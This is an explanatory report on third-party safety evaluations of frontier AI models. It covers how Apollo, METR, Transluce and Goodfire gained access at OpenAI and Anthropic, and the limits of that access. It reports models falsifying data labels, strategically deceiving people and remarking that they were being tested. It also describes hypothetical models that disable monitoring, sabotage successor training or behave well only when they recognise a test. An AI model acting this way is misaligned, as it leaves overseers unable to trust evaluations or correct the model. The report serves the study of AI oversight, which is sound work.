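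Apollo Research lists 18 such assessments between August 2024 and October 2026, 13 of them for OpenAI. Its September 2026 test of GPT-6 Astra shows the limits of these assessments. Apollo had a near-final version for three days and could see the model's reasoning on only two of them. Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. But 41–51% of Astra's samples included a remark that this might be a test. Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

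A little arithmetic helps explain this caution. Suppose a model always behaves well when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes a share a of the tests and misbehaves at rate r in the rest, the testers will observe

observed rate = (1 − a) × r

If Astra recognized a test only when it said so, which it did in half of them, r would be about 0.34%, which is still very low. r would be as high as Sol's 36% only if Astra recognized about 99.5% of the tests, often without saying so. Apollo could hardly rule this out in three days by reading what the model wrote, though it may seem unlikely.

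Other models caused similar problems. Google's Gemini 4 Argon mentioned being tested so often that Apollo had less confidence in its good results. The model once wrote "hello evaluators reading my chain-of-thought". In February 2026 Apollo declined to give any formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

### From single models to whole companies

METR had already begun to assess companies as well as models. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered four companies' internal use of AI agents during one month, and METR could read the models' raw reasoning.

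In May, METR (2026) published a review of the part of Anthropic's risk report about the danger of AI automating research. METR also published an updated review accounting for changes it expected Anthropic to make, with an appendix on how the two versions differed. Readers could therefore see some of what the outside review had changed, which is rarely possible with a system card, although METR was still responding to a case that Anthropic had written.

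### Apollo's argument for access during training

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), from September 29, gives three reasons why testing the final model is not enough:

- Some of the worst risks come from models that a company uses internally long before release. Such a model might sabotage the training of its successor.
- Risk depends on the company as well as the model. A test of the model can't show whether the company's monitoring covers all its agents or how staff respond to a warning.
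- Models increasingly recognize tests.

Apollo added that tests of the final model could not have caught a recent incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

Tests of the final model can also miss what happened during training. Suppose that halfway through training, a model tries to turn off its monitoring in 5% of runs. The developer penalizes every attempt it catches, and the final model makes no visible attempts. The model may have stopped trying, or it may have learned to try only in ways that nobody notices. Tests of the final model would give the same result in both cases. An evaluator with saved versions from earlier in training and records of what the developer rewarded might be able to tell them apart. Apollo's study of o3 with OpenAI had already shown the value of such access, since it found that reward-seeking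 increased during a training run.

On October 1, Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) turned the argument into four claims a developer should be able to make about subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the controls on itself or its successors. Each claim requires different evidence.

| The developer's claim | What an outsider would need to check it |
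|---|---|
| Training did not encourage subversion | Saved versions of the model, training tasks and rewards |
| Strong tests do not bring it out | The company's tests and results, and time to run new ones |
| The model never attempted it during internal use | Records of internal use and behavior that monitors flagged |
| People would detect reasoning about subversion | Raw reasoning and access to the monitoring systems |

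Apollo had a commercial interest in this proposal, because it sells evaluations and would be an obvious choice to do the work. The argument is still convincing, especially about internal use, which outsiders can't assess without the company's records. It is weaker on test recognition, because a model can recognize an embedded evaluator's tests too. The embedded evaluator's advantage there comes mainly from examining what the model did when nobody was testing it.

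### The promises and the terms

In September 2026 Anthropic committed to stronger outside assessment, and on September 12 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to give independent evaluators "employee-like access". Ten days later OpenAI published principles for outside assessors. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), one principle gives the company time to fix problems before evaluators publish their findings. Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose voluntary commitments included working with outside auditors or evaluators.

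Anthropic moved first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious users or competitors, so it would let evaluators see the information and publish their evidence and conclusions. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), METR had six people at Anthropic, and the company could not veto their reports. Anthropic was also working with the nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture on more restrictive terms.

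A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described a different assignment for each organization. Apollo would investigate its four claims. Transluce would examine whether OpenAI's internal tests catch behavior such as deception and manipulation. METR would look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far and choose its own priorities within that run. METR and OpenAI had also provisionally agreed on another test of OpenAI's monitoring.

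Goodfire's researchers would instead use interpretability to monitor and debug training, mainly for OpenAI's own staff, and publish some of their findings. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought this looked a lot like contract work.

The table compares the other main arrangements.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Six | Six | Staff whom OpenAI approves |
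| Duration | About 11 weeks for its November report | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Employee-like | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and staff | A handful of models, selected internal tests and many transcripts |
| Who pays | METR accepts no payment; Anthropic supplies tokens | OpenAI supplies computing; Apollo's general policy is to charge a market price | Transluce accepts no payment; OpenAI covers computing |
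| Right to publish | Yes, and Anthropic has no veto | Two public reports | One report, on released models only |
| Redaction | Anthropic can remove non-public information | OpenAI can ask to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavorable | OpenAI sees the report first and can ask to remove non-public information |

OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication. Computer security researchers often accept a delay, because publishing a weakness before anyone has fixed it helps attackers. A delay does more harm when the finding is about whether a model is safe to release, since the public may learn of it only after the release.

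Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of one of these agreements. Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but is not allowed to publish results about such models, so the public report will leave out the kind of model that worries Apollo most. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access, and Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce can take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted report. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's, and it intends to do a more complete assessment in early 2027.

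Apollo Research accepted an unusual restriction. According to terms quoted by Mowshowitz, it can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects readers from rumors, but it also lets OpenAI hold back something an employee has revealed. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions. Apollo calls such rights "meta-transparency".

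### What METR saw but could not publish

METR's first major report after Anthropic's announcement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), tested these rights. It examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed Anthropic staff about 15 times and reviewed internal data on computing, staffing and AI use.

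METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speedup. On one benchmark, the estimated rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, but other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

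METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic described these redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR disclosed the redactions at the top of the report and included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

When METR assessed four companies in the spring with less access than this, it reported that redactions had hidden almost nothing important to its conclusions. Deeper access therefore gave METR better evidence, but readers could check less of it. They could see that the estimate was uncertain, but they had to trust METR's judgment about why it was near 2 rather than, say, 1.4. Outsiders also can't repeat work that depends on a company's private data. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, which is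 in early talks with Anthropic about evaluations, said that repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

### Apollo's dispute with OpenAI

Safety researchers criticized OpenAI's program as soon as it was announced, telling NPR that it fell far short of Altman's pledge (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mowshowitz agreed but was glad that OpenAI had chosen credible partners without being forced to.

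In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI was treating the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". OpenAI's head of research, Mark Chen, called this a "mischaracterization" of the access the company had first intended to give. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026), which includes both statements, reports that talks were continuing. Apollo had already said that the pilot's terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation, according to EconoTimes.

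If Meinke's description is right, Apollo could at best use the pilot to answer part of its question about training, and only for one model. The pilot couldn't show whether models had attempted subversion during internal use or whether OpenAI would have noticed. Nightingale, a nonprofit AI safety group, likewise judged the access insufficient to assess the claims. Some of the disagreement may be about timing, since OpenAI had planned Apollo's work in two stages and Chen referred to "initial" access. But an assessor with only four months can spend much of that time waiting for the remaining access.

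### Whether evaluations change what companies do

A more basic objection is that outside evaluations make companies look more careful than they are but have not stopped them from releasing models. None of the 18 entries on Apollo's list describes a release that Apollo's findings prevented. In 2025 Apollo found that an early version of Claude Opus 4 deceived people strategically more than any other frontier model it had studied, and Anthropic still released Claude Opus 4.

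This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Apollo had not tested the version that Anthropic released. A developer that hears about a problem early can fix it and then release the model, which may be better than canceling it. But outsiders may not be able to tell whether the company fixed the problem or ignored the warning. Access to the training records would help, which is another reason for evaluators to start earlier.

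The new arrangements still leave power with the companies. Transluce's published terms give it no say over whether OpenAI releases a model. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) concedes that the assessments "may not amount to much" if companies withhold access or resources or give the findings little weight in their decisions. Apollo proposes having developers state specific safety claims and publicly reporting whether the evidence supports them. A company could still release a model after a bad report, but the public would know what the report found.

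Evaluators have also tried to avoid giving companies too much credibility. In 2024, METR corrected the belief that it was an auditor, and Transluce says embedded assessments can't replace other forms of public oversight. But evaluators can't control how companies use these arrangements. According to Faisal, OpenAI argues that the US government lacks the expertise to evaluate frontier models, and that the industry can keep itself safe by hosting outside organizations such as Apollo. Even an assessment too narrow to establish much could therefore help the company argue against regulation. Evaluators' best defense is to publish the limits of their assessments, as Apollo did in December, but this works only if lawmakers hear about the limits as well as the program.

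### Independence from whom

Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess, or depend on it financially or operationally. METR refuses payment, so it meets the financial requirement better than most evaluators. The operational requirement is harder to meet, because METR's team uses Anthropic's equipment and offices and can work there only as long as Anthropic allows it.

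Evaluators with other work have more freedom to criticize. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists several assessments of DeepSeek and Qwen, two families of Chinese open-weight models, that METR carried out without any company's involvement. Apollo depends more on OpenAI, which accounts for almost three-quarters of the assessments on Apollo's list. Apollo still criticized OpenAI publicly, which is encouraging, but nobody can count how often evaluators kept quiet to protect their access.

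Even a fixed fee, which Apollo's rules allow, can make an evaluator want the next contract. Donations avoid this, but donors may not be able to fund enough teams to work inside every major developer.

Goodfire has the most complicated position. Anthropic owns part of it, while OpenAI is giving it access to the training of models that compete with Anthropic's. Anthropic's definition of independence covers evaluators who own shares in the company they assess, but here a competitor of that company owns shares in the evaluator. Anthropic might benefit from harsh findings about OpenAI or from anything it learned about OpenAI's methods. There is no evidence that either has happened, and OpenAI's protocols include "cool off" periods and the disclosure of conflicts of interest.

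OpenAI had also considered buying Goodfire, and a possible sale could give an assessor a reason to please the company it assesses. Mowshowitz relays a report that Goodfire declined because it thought it could do more good by not selling. These ties matter less while Goodfire mainly helps OpenAI's researchers find faults in their models, since the researchers want accurate answers. They would matter much more if OpenAI publicly cited Goodfire's work as independent evidence that its models are safe.
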